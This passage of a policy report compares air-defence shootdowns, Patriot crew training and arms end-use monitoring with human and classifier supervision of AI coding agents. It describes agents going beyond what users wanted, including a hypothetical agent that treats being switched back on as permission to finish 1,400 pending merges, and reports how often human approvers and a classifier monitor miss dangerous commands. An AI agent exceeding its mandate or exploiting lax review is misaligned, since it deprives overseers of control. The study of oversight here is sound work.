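A Buk battery normally has a vehicle with a large radar to find targets, a command vehicle for the officers in charge, and one or more launchers. Each launcher has its own radar and can fire without the other vehicles, and on that day one launcher was working alone in a farm field. Bode and Watts quote the weapons expert Steven Zaloga, who explained that a Buk crew lacks the information an air traffic controller has and knows little more than that something is flying at 33,000 feet.

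Nobody has publicly identified the crew that fired the missile, so the familiar account, in which untrained separatists got hold of a weapon they didn't understand, is unproved. In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three separatist leaders to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted a fourth man. None of the three had fired the missile. Two had organised the launcher's transport and protection, and the third was the senior commander with authority over its use. The court said the documents did not show who the crew were, who gave the order or why (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

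According to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 17 November 2022 judgment* (2022), the court established where the missile came from and found that the crew fired it deliberately, apparently in the mistaken belief that the target was a military aircraft. The judges still treated this as murder because the crew meant to kill whoever was on board. They also observed that firing a Buk takes a highly trained crew. That counts somewhat against the story that untrained separatists fired the missile, although the observation is about the weapon in general and isn't evidence about this particular crew.

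Other evidence points towards Russian soldiers. Dutch police and their international partners traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk. The University of Newcastle's *Why is the MH17 investigation shutting down* explains that the investigators believe the crew came from the same brigade. However, they had no telephone traffic from the crew, and Russia obstructed their inquiries. In February 2023 they concluded that their evidence was too weak for further prosecutions.

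Two international bodies have since ruled against Russia, though neither ruling identifies the crew that fired the missile. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, found that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the shootdown. The court did not need to decide whether separatists or Russian soldiers had fired the missile, because it considered Russia answerable for both.

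If the crew came from the 53rd Brigade, trained soldiers made this mistake while working without the rest of their battery, and if they were separatists, they may also have lacked training. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the separatists' senior commander, Igor Girkin, was in regular contact with Moscow about military support, including anti-aircraft weapons that came with trained specialists. He evidently knew that such weapons need skilled people, although the court found no proof that he knew about this launcher before it fired. One of his subordinates had arranged for the launcher to come from Russia, and it went into action without the vehicles that normally accompany it.

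The most obvious way to prevent the shootdown would have been to end the launcher's isolation. With a command vehicle and a connection to civil air traffic data, the crew would have had a much better chance of recognising an airliner on a scheduled route. They might still have failed to do so. Bode and Watts report a suspicion that older Buks have trouble distinguishing civilian aircraft, because Soviet designers built them for an open war with NATO, in which few airliners would be flying. As in Tehran, closing the airspace would have protected the airliner regardless of who was operating the launcher. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down over the region in the preceding four weeks, but Ukraine kept the airspace open at the airliner's altitude, and all but one of the airlines using it kept to their routes.

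### Iran Air 655 and the better-equipped ship

Rich, professional forces have made such mistakes too. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes belonged to the world's best-funded navy and carried Aegis, a combat system that could track many targets at once and was among the most advanced at sea.

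The USS Vincennes was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats when the airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had decided not to fire at an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy responded by giving its captains more freedom to shoot first. The Vincennes's Aegis system picked up Flight 655 at 10:47, and the ship's captain decided to fire at 10:51.

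During those four minutes his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. In fact it was climbing, and Aegis displayed this correctly. Bode and Watts attribute the confusion mainly to a change of track number. Aegis had first given the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number another ship was using. It reassigned 4474 to an American attack aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, so any question he asked about 4474 would now be about the attack aircraft, which was descending. An air defence officer could have caught the mistake by checking the altitude on a display, but didn't.

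The crew of the Vincennes also sent several radio warnings and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening on those channels. A better-prepared crew would have known that a busy airline pilot was about as likely as an attacker to stay silent.

The USS Sides, a frigate in the same waters, had no Aegis system but received the same radar data through a link with the Vincennes. Its captain decided not to fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft, and the Vincennes's crew could have learned of his judgement if they had asked in time. His electronics specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes launched its missiles.

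The comparison with the Sides doesn't prove that simpler equipment is safer, because the two captains made their decisions under different pressure. The Vincennes was in a gunfight and the Sides, as far as Bode and Watts report, was not. Several senior people in the Vincennes's control room were also reportedly uncomfortable with their computerised duties, and the ship was so close to the airfield that its long-range radar gave it little extra time. But the comparison does rule out some explanations, since the Vincennes had the data, the money and the technology, and a professional navy had trained its crew. The crew misread correct information from their system, whereas the problem in the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 was too much trust in the system. The US Navy spent seven years studying the human side of the accident and redesigned the Aegis displays.

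### What does not travel with the launcher

In all three cases, people or machines outside the crew had information that would have saved the aircraft. Iran's coordination centre had approved PS752's departure, civil controllers knew MH17 was an airliner, and the Vincennes's own computers showed that the aircraft was climbing. That information either didn't reach the person deciding whether to fire or reached them in a form they couldn't use in the seconds or minutes available. Competence therefore depends partly on the organisation around the operator, which needs working communications, up-to-date data about other aircraft, and superiors who notice a mistake and can stop it.

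Russia could sell Iran 29 launchers, and an arms supplier can teach a crew to align a radar. But a supplier can't easily provide a radio network that keeps working in a crisis, or make a foreign government close its airspace. A supplier that tests only whether the crew can operate the launcher would miss most of what went wrong in the shootdown of PS752.

This finding has limits. The Vincennes had a strong organisation around it, so having one does not always prevent such mistakes. Individual decisions also mattered. PS752 would have been saved if the operator had obeyed the order to hold fire, and the captain of the Sides made the right choice with the same radar data as the Vincennes. Organisational failures are also easy to find after any accident, just as any AI accident looks in hindsight like a failure of containment.

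Three disasters in 32 years are also a poor basis for estimating how often crews make such errors. Bode and Watts count at least 89 militaries with air defence systems of this general kind, and nobody records the airliners that their crews correctly leave alone. The cases are much more useful for showing how precautions fail.

One of those failures is directly relevant to the advice that AI agents should refer uncertain cases to a person. The operator in Tehran referred his case, got no answer, and fired 20 seconds later. If the bicycle shop sets its agent to ask the owner about doubtful merges of customer records, it also has to decide what the agent does while the owner is asleep. Those merges can wait until morning, but a crew that expects a cruise missile within seconds finds it much harder to wait. Its commanders have to make waiting safer by answering quickly and keeping airliners out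 of range.

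## Does training make people safe supervisors of automated systems?

The US Army had trained its Patriot missile crews, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot is an air defence system that can find, classify and fire at a target by itself while the crew watches. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) recounts that American crews used it 11 times during the invasion of Iraq. Nine of those engagements stopped ballistic missiles, and the other two hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Bode and Watts also describe a close call in which a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it.

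John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked the laboratory why the crews had made these mistakes.

### Two modes and two shootdowns

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies a target, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew's job is then supervisory control, in which the machine acts while a human watches and intervenes when needed. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the crew has few points at which it can influence an automatic engagement.

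Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and busier airspace, where a wrong classification is much more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

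The Army was very pleased with Patriot after that war, perhaps on weak grounds. According to official figures, it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a report for a congressional committee that put the figure below 9%. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

In March 2003, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft, got no response, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The British inquiry listed the classification criteria among the causes of the shootdown because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq was known to have.

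After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement on 2 April. Hawley gives the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist.
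2. The tactical director, the officer coordinating the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them prepared to fire and did not intend them to fire yet.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Standby was the only thing holding the system back, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected interception point, the missile switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it homed in on the F-18, which happened to be there.

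In slightly different earlier accounts, Hawley said the system misclassified the F-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Either way, the tactical director didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or forgot under pressure, and so didn't realise he was giving an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight.

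The standby arrangement was a reasonable precaution, but it made a routine order dangerous. The bicycle shop could make the same mistake. Suppose the owner pauses the agent while 1,400 merges are waiting, then switches it back on to look at the list. If the agent treats being switched on as permission to continue, it will finish the merges before she has read the first page.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

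After 1991 the Army cut both the training of Patriot crews and the experience it required of them. By the time Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wrote *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, an officer with no Patriot background could qualify to run a battery's engagements in about eight months, with as few as four of those on the job. Enlisted operators took about nine months, but more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance.

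Israel used the same missile and took at least 31 months to qualify an officer for the equivalent post, including time in junior positions. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation trained people for the right length of time. Their comparison makes the US Army look like an outlier, but they give no accident rates, so it can't show how many mistakes another year of training would have prevented.

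The content of the crews' training may have mattered more than its length. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army judged them ready when they could perform those routines well. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it saw, but the training never included this information. A crew could therefore pass every drill without encountering a case in which the computer was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

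Hawley argues that a more automated machine often needs a more skilled operator. The computer takes over the routine work, so operators get less practice and are left with the unusual cases. To overrule the computer, they need to know how it classifies targets and where it tends to go wrong. They also check it less as it becomes more reliable. In his view, a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice.

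Hawley had said much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. A warning written 11 years in advance deserves more weight than an explanation written afterwards, although Hawley admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will happen than when or how often.

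He sets three conditions for using a system like Patriot prudently:

- Users accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when to trust it and when to look harder.
- Operators have real expertise, which they build through hands-on practice with difficult cases.
- Developers try the system out with its users early enough to change the design.

A longer course would mainly improve expertise. Crews can't learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them about its known faults, and they usually see the design too late to change it.

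### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. It also gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a target, which gives commanders what they had wanted from standby without the danger that standby carried.

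The Army did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving people to new jobs before they became proficient. Hawley's team had demonstrated a different kind of course with the Air Defense School, using expert instructors and deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult tasks with feedback). The trial went well by the team's criteria. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method. Around 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

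It is hard to say whether the new training made the crews safer. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles during the invasion. This prevented further shootdowns regardless of how well the crews were trained. It would also have made it difficult to stop a ballistic missile in time, but no more came. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when something unscripted happened.

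### Twenty-four hours of boredom

Michael Vane, the general who asked for the investigation, had described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment. Hawley doubted that anyone can do so reliably. People are very poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it. After more than 35 years of work on such systems, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job.

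This seems to conflict with his demand for more training. If people can't watch a screen attentively for hours, another year at school won't change that. The two positions are compatible if training and attention are separate problems. Training gives an operator who is already looking at a suspicious track a better chance of knowing what to check and whether to wait, but it does much less to ensure that the operator is looking.

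Hawley points to a few organisations that stay careful for years, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their habits are worth copying, but an air traffic controller spends the shift directing aircraft, which probably makes it easier to stay alert than watching a computer that rarely needs help. These organisations may stay careful as much because their staff have something to do as because of their training.

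### Training as part of an arms sale

When the US government sells a weapon such as Patriot to another government, the package normally includes training, spare parts and technical support. American law also treats training as an export in its own right. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a company that trains foreigners to use a weapon provides a "defense service" and needs the government's approval, even if everything it teaches is already public.

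The rule makes sense against misuse, because a weapon is much less useful to an enemy who can't operate it. But it raises the risk of accidents. A force that obtains a launcher through diversion can't lawfully get American instruction in using it safely, though its operators need that training most.

Approved buyers face a different problem when trained people leave. Armed Forces Journal describes constant turnover in American Patriot units, caused partly by two wars and partly by the Army's ordinary personnel rules. A foreign buyer whose first crews get promoted has to train replacements and may have fewer experts to teach them.

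The strongest case for fast training comes from Ukraine. In early 2023 the US Army taught about 65 Ukrainian soldiers to operate and maintain the Patriot air defence system in roughly ten weeks at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. The base's commander said they learned quickly and credited their knowledge of air defence and their combat experience. In May a Ukrainian Patriot crew shot down a Kinzhal, one of Russia's fastest missiles.

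These soldiers learned quickly because they already knew most of the job and only had to learn a new machine. Someone with no background also has to learn what an attack looks like and when to hold fire, so ten weeks is a poor guide to how long their training would take.

Shooting down enemy missiles also doesn't show that a crew can recognise friendly aircraft. The American crews of 2003 stopped nine ballistic missiles and would have looked excellent by that measure. Ukraine's crews had a large advantage because the country closed its airspace to airliners on the first day of the full-scale invasion, but they still had to avoid shooting down their own air force's planes. A Ukrainian member of parliament alleged that a Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's F-16s in August 2024, but officials did not confirm this at the time.

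### How carefully do people supervise AI agents?

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than a Patriot does. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked the user to approve each command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

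If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so that approval rate doesn't prove that anybody is careless. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions went on.

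The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. In this experiment, adding a human to the classifier would have raised the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify making the classifier the default, a change that also lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and nobody had told them what to look for. The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. Some were in the set because an employee had noticed the problem and refused. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review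 with the classifier on important infrastructure.

People did better in a smaller preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). One likely reason they did better is that each person saw only a handful of bad requests in a short session and had no time to tire of them. The experiment also tested rules that users wrote in advance, a possible way to avoid fatigue. In the initial sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

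Reports from ordinary use suggest that many people give up on reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, and training would not help a user who sees only the file's name.

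Experience can make people less watchful. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate, or they may have been lucky for a long time, as the Patriot crews were before 2003. Interviews and surveys can't easily separate the two. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns tool makers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

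### Do training, warnings or expertise reduce over-reliance?

A good supervisor accepts the machine's advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Someone who becomes more suspicious of all advice will catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and may do no better overall.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, they accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The interface changed how much people trusted the AI but did not make them any better at telling good advice from bad.

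Their supervision also made the results worse. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore made the appropriate choice in 63.9% of trials, whereas copying the AI would have been appropriate in 75%.

Short warnings can reduce trust in AI. In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief warnings cut the persuasive effect of AI by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). But a reader can resist persuasion by discounting everything the AI writes, and a shop assistant who discounts everything will reject good merges along with bad ones.

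*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) measured accuracy instead. It had people rank items by their usefulness for survival, with an AI assistant's help, before and after a lesson in AI literacy. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings, but people whose rankings were better before they consulted the assistant tended to finish with more accurate ones. The assistant tended to repeat users' mistakes back to them, and its advice was worse when it did, so the people who knew least also got the worst advice.

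Longer training also leaves a good deal of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the loss, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

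Knowledge of the subject itself seems to protect people better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
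|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong, but they were right more than twice as often as the beginners. When the suggestions were correct (middle column), the three groups performed almost equally well. Like the Army's drills, hospital tests that used only a working system would therefore not reveal which staff could cope with a faulty one.

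*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a recent simulation study, similarly found that doctors at the higher of two levels of radiology training had about one-tenth the odds of being swayed by the AI compared with those at the lower level. The study involved only 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller.

A large study of coding also provides indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices ended with a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Since the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, it may have rated people as experts partly because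 things went well. The study's measure of success was whether people got what they wanted, which is different from whether they avoided doing damage.

Expertise in this study meant knowledge of the task, and people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow. This is encouraging for the bicycle shop, because the owner may know things that a course in AI would not have taught her, such as that the two J. Patels at one address are mother and son.

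### How much of this applies to the bicycle shop?

The Patriot crews and the shop assistant share a weakness, since both learn to trust a machine because it is nearly always right. Unlike the crews, the assistant has time to rest and look up the order history before approving a merge of duplicate records. The shop can also have the agent present all its merges as one plan instead of asking 1,400 times. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people at least read the plans.

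In other respects the shop is worse off. It can't spend 31 months preparing an assistant, and a supplier may change the agent several times in that period. Hawley wanted operators to learn from experience where a machine fails, which is difficult if the failures change with every update. Knowledge of the customers remains useful, though.

The shop would therefore do better to spend its limited training time on skills that don't require constant alertness. The owner can learn in an afternoon how to restrict the agent's account, cut off its access and restore a backup. A classifier can do most of the monitoring, as long as someone remembers that it also misses problems.

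For the checks that remain, the shop can occasionally plant a mistake, as the experiments did. The owner might add two different customers with the same name to the list of proposed merges and see whether the assistant notices. Hawley and colleagues warn that surprises become routine once trainees have seen them often enough. An assistant who has learned to spot namesakes after catching three pairs may still approve a different kind of bad merge, such as one that combines one customer's old address with another's new one.

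## Can a supplier check how its product is used after delivery?

After the US government sells Stinger missiles to allies, it sends officials to count them, because one person can carry a Stinger and bring down an airliner with it. These visits could in principle also reveal problems that training doesn't prevent, such as a unit whose skilled operators have all moved to other jobs, but officials mostly check that the weapons are still where they should be. The supplier of a hosted AI model can see far more, because every request passes through its computers, but suppliers have mainly used this access to look for malicious customers.

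### How officials check a Stinger

Foreign buyers of American arms accept conditions before delivery. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs the Pentagon's side of arms sales, lists them in its manual chapter *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*. Buyers must use the arms only for agreed purposes, protect them about as well as the United States would, get written consent before passing them on, and let American officials inspect them. Since 1996, the Arms Export Control Act has required the president to run a monitoring programme that gives, as far as practicable, "reasonable assurance" that buyers comply.

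Two programmes do this work. As Spindel explains on the website of the Forum on the Arms Trade, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers sales that companies make directly to foreign buyers. Golden Sentry gives most equipment only "routine" monitoring. It reserves "enhanced" monitoring for a short list of sensitive items, including Stingers and night-vision devices. For a Stinger, enhanced monitoring works roughly like this:

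1. American inspectors certify the buyer's storage site before any missiles arrive.
2. The US military service that supplies the missiles sends their serial numbers to a central database.
3. Officials from the American embassy check every missile against its serial number within about 90 days, and then once a year. They also count the gripstocks, the reusable handles that fire the missiles.
4. They inspect the seals on the containers. One official said that if he found a broken seal, he would check the missile for signs of tampering.
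5. The buyer reports any missile that it fires, loses or destroys, and the officials update the database.

These checks do find things. In one country, an official counting night-vision devices discovered that some had disappeared.

But these inspections reveal little about the people who use the weapons. In May 2026 DSCA issued *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), which sets new criteria for choosing which items need enhanced monitoring. The criteria cover secret technology, built-in encryption, and weapons that terrorists could easily carry and hide. None of them concerns the risk that the buyer's own crew will shoot at the wrong aircraft. A unit could therefore pass every inspection even if its operators can't tell an airliner from a bomber.

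### One check every three months

Routine monitoring is much lighter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in *Excess Defense Articles* (December 2025), a report on surplus American equipment that the Pentagon gives away or sells cheaply. Embassy officials must observe at least one item, or group of items, in each country every quarter. They do this alongside their other duties and get no funding for it. Officials in Greece said that spotting American equipment in a military parade could count as an observation.

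In one country, the database listed more than 480,000 items under routine monitoring, and the embassy had one funded post for all end-use monitoring. If each quarterly check covered a single item, inspecting every item once would take more than 120,000 years. The checks can't show how well a country is looking after what it received. The Pentagon can still defend them as a sensible use of scarce staff, since officials look first at ships, aircraft and vehicles, and not every spare part needs an annual inspection.

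Surplus equipment is old and often needs repair. Before a transfer, American officials consider whether the recipient can operate and maintain the item, but they seldom find out afterwards whether they were right. The monitoring database has a field for an item's status, such as "undergoing repair", but GAO found it blank for every surplus item in its sample. DSCA officials said the best way to measure the programme would be to ask recipients whether the equipment had helped them build or keep a capability, but they do not routinely ask. In one case, an official learned that a country had failed to provide the expected crews and money for three donated vessels, and the State Department then sought further assurances. A supplier worried about unprepared operators would want this kind of follow-up in every case.

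### 158 incidents and three reports to Congress

When officials do notice a problem, they are supposed to tell the State Department, which investigates possible breaches of the sale conditions. GAO reported in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that DSCA was tracking 158 incidents as of February 2025, 53 of them still open. The State Department had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. For 76 of the 158, the tracker had no information on the status or findings of any investigation. The department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and couldn't show that it had considered whether to report most of the rest.

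One official did not remember a 2020 report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. Another had not investigated a 2022 report that an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile, even though the tracker listed the missile's serial number. GAO picked 12 incidents to study closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation.

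These figures don't show how often buyers break the rules. Some of the incidents turned out not to be violations, and others were never reported. The Pentagon's manual tells embassy officials to report every potential violation immediately, but the State Department doesn't want to be told about every one and has never issued guidance on which kinds to report to it. One of its officials wanted to know about any breach of the storage rules, while another thought the embassy could deal with a hole in a fence itself. A Pentagon official said that embassies might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting the host government.

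This fear is a real obstacle to finding out about accidents. A buyer that expects punishment has a reason to hide a lost missile, and an inspector who expects a diplomatic row has a reason to help hide it. Buyers themselves reported 15 of the incidents in the tracker, so some are willing to admit problems. A promise not to punish honest losses, like the amnesty Ori Segal recommended after the Binance theft, would probably help here too.

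The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including written guidance on what to report and how to investigate. GAO's review did not cover commercial sales, which fall under Blue Lantern. John Lindsay-Poland, a campaigner against arms trafficking, told The Intercept that these sales make up most American arms exports (*The State Department Isn't Telling Congress*).

Since then, policy has moved towards faster sales. In February 2026 the White House told officials to find "efficiencies" in enhanced monitoring (*President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy*). The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interprets most of these instructions as calls for less regulation. DSCA says its new criteria strengthen the programme, although a general, admiral or senior civilian must now sign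 any military department's request to add an item to the list. A shorter list could give inspectors more time for each item or simply reduce inspection.

### How the checks in Ukraine improved

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the American embassy in Kyiv closed, and nobody was there to count the thousands of missiles that arrived. American officials resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine that October. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) attributed the overdue inventories to poor coordination between agencies and too few American staff on the ground.

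The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found a large improvement within a year:

| | June 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sensitive equipment provided | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Share of items with overdue inventories | 60% | 12% |
| Value of those items | $1 billion | $200 million |

The Intercept attributes the improvement partly to extra staff. The inspector general gives more of the credit to better procedures, which also take people and money to run. Ukraine's forces began sending quarterly inventories, which American officials compared with the database line by line. The US military services sent serial numbers before shipping, and crews at the supply hubs in Poland learned which items needed tracking. Neither source gives a figure for the added staff or spending, so the cost of the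 improvement is unclear.

The improvement was also partly in paperwork. Ukrainian soldiers had fired many of the overdue missiles in 2022 and 2023 without recording the serial numbers. Once the reports came in, officials marked those missiles as used and no longer counted them as overdue. The comparison also turned up 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or used but still had. Self-reporting evidently works better when somebody checks the reports. It also depends on a willing partner, and Ukraine had a reason to cooperate because it needed the next shipment.

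This database would list a Stinger as "expended in combat" whether it hit a Russian or a Ukrainian helicopter. The record would be complete and accurate, but nobody reading it would know that a crew needed more training.

### Where the weapons are, or how people use them?

GAO examined this limit in *Yemen* (2022). A Saudi-led coalition began fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2015. The Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. United Nations investigators documented dozens of coalition air strikes that killed or injured civilians, including people at weddings and funerals and children on buses.

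DSCA officials told GAO that neither routine nor enhanced monitoring is meant to show whether or how the two countries used American equipment in Yemen. The United States investigated claims that the Emirates had given armoured vehicles to local allies without permission. But the Pentagon had reported no cases of possible unauthorised use, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. In practice, monitoring therefore covered where the weapons were and who had them, although the law also requires the programme to cover their use.

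Some of the civilian deaths were probably mistakes, and the Yemen report shows that learning from them would take both access to the operations that caused them and changes in procedure. A former State Department adviser to the Saudi military said that most of the coalition's civilian casualties came from strikes on targets chosen at short notice, while American training had concentrated on strikes planned in advance. The US Air Force saw real progress in the Saudi operations it could observe, but its advisers had no access to the Saudi unit that handled the short-notice strikes. The coalition's own investigators blamed "technical error" for some of the deaths, and the UN team worried that the investigators kept reaching this conclusion without any apparent change in procedures.

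Counting bombs would not have revealed any of this. An adviser would have had to sit in the control room, which a sovereign government can refuse. Pentagon officials cited this right to refuse as one reason monitoring operational use would be extremely challenging. The State Department has issued guidance on responding to reports of civilian harm, but the Pentagon had not finished its part of that work by early 2026, according to GAO.

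### What AI suppliers look for

The supplier of a hosted model can monitor how it is used because the supplier runs it. To run the bicycle shop's agent, the supplier has to receive the shop's instructions, the list of tools the agent can use and the result of each action. It can examine every request automatically, whereas an inspector of exported AI chips can at best confirm where the chips are.

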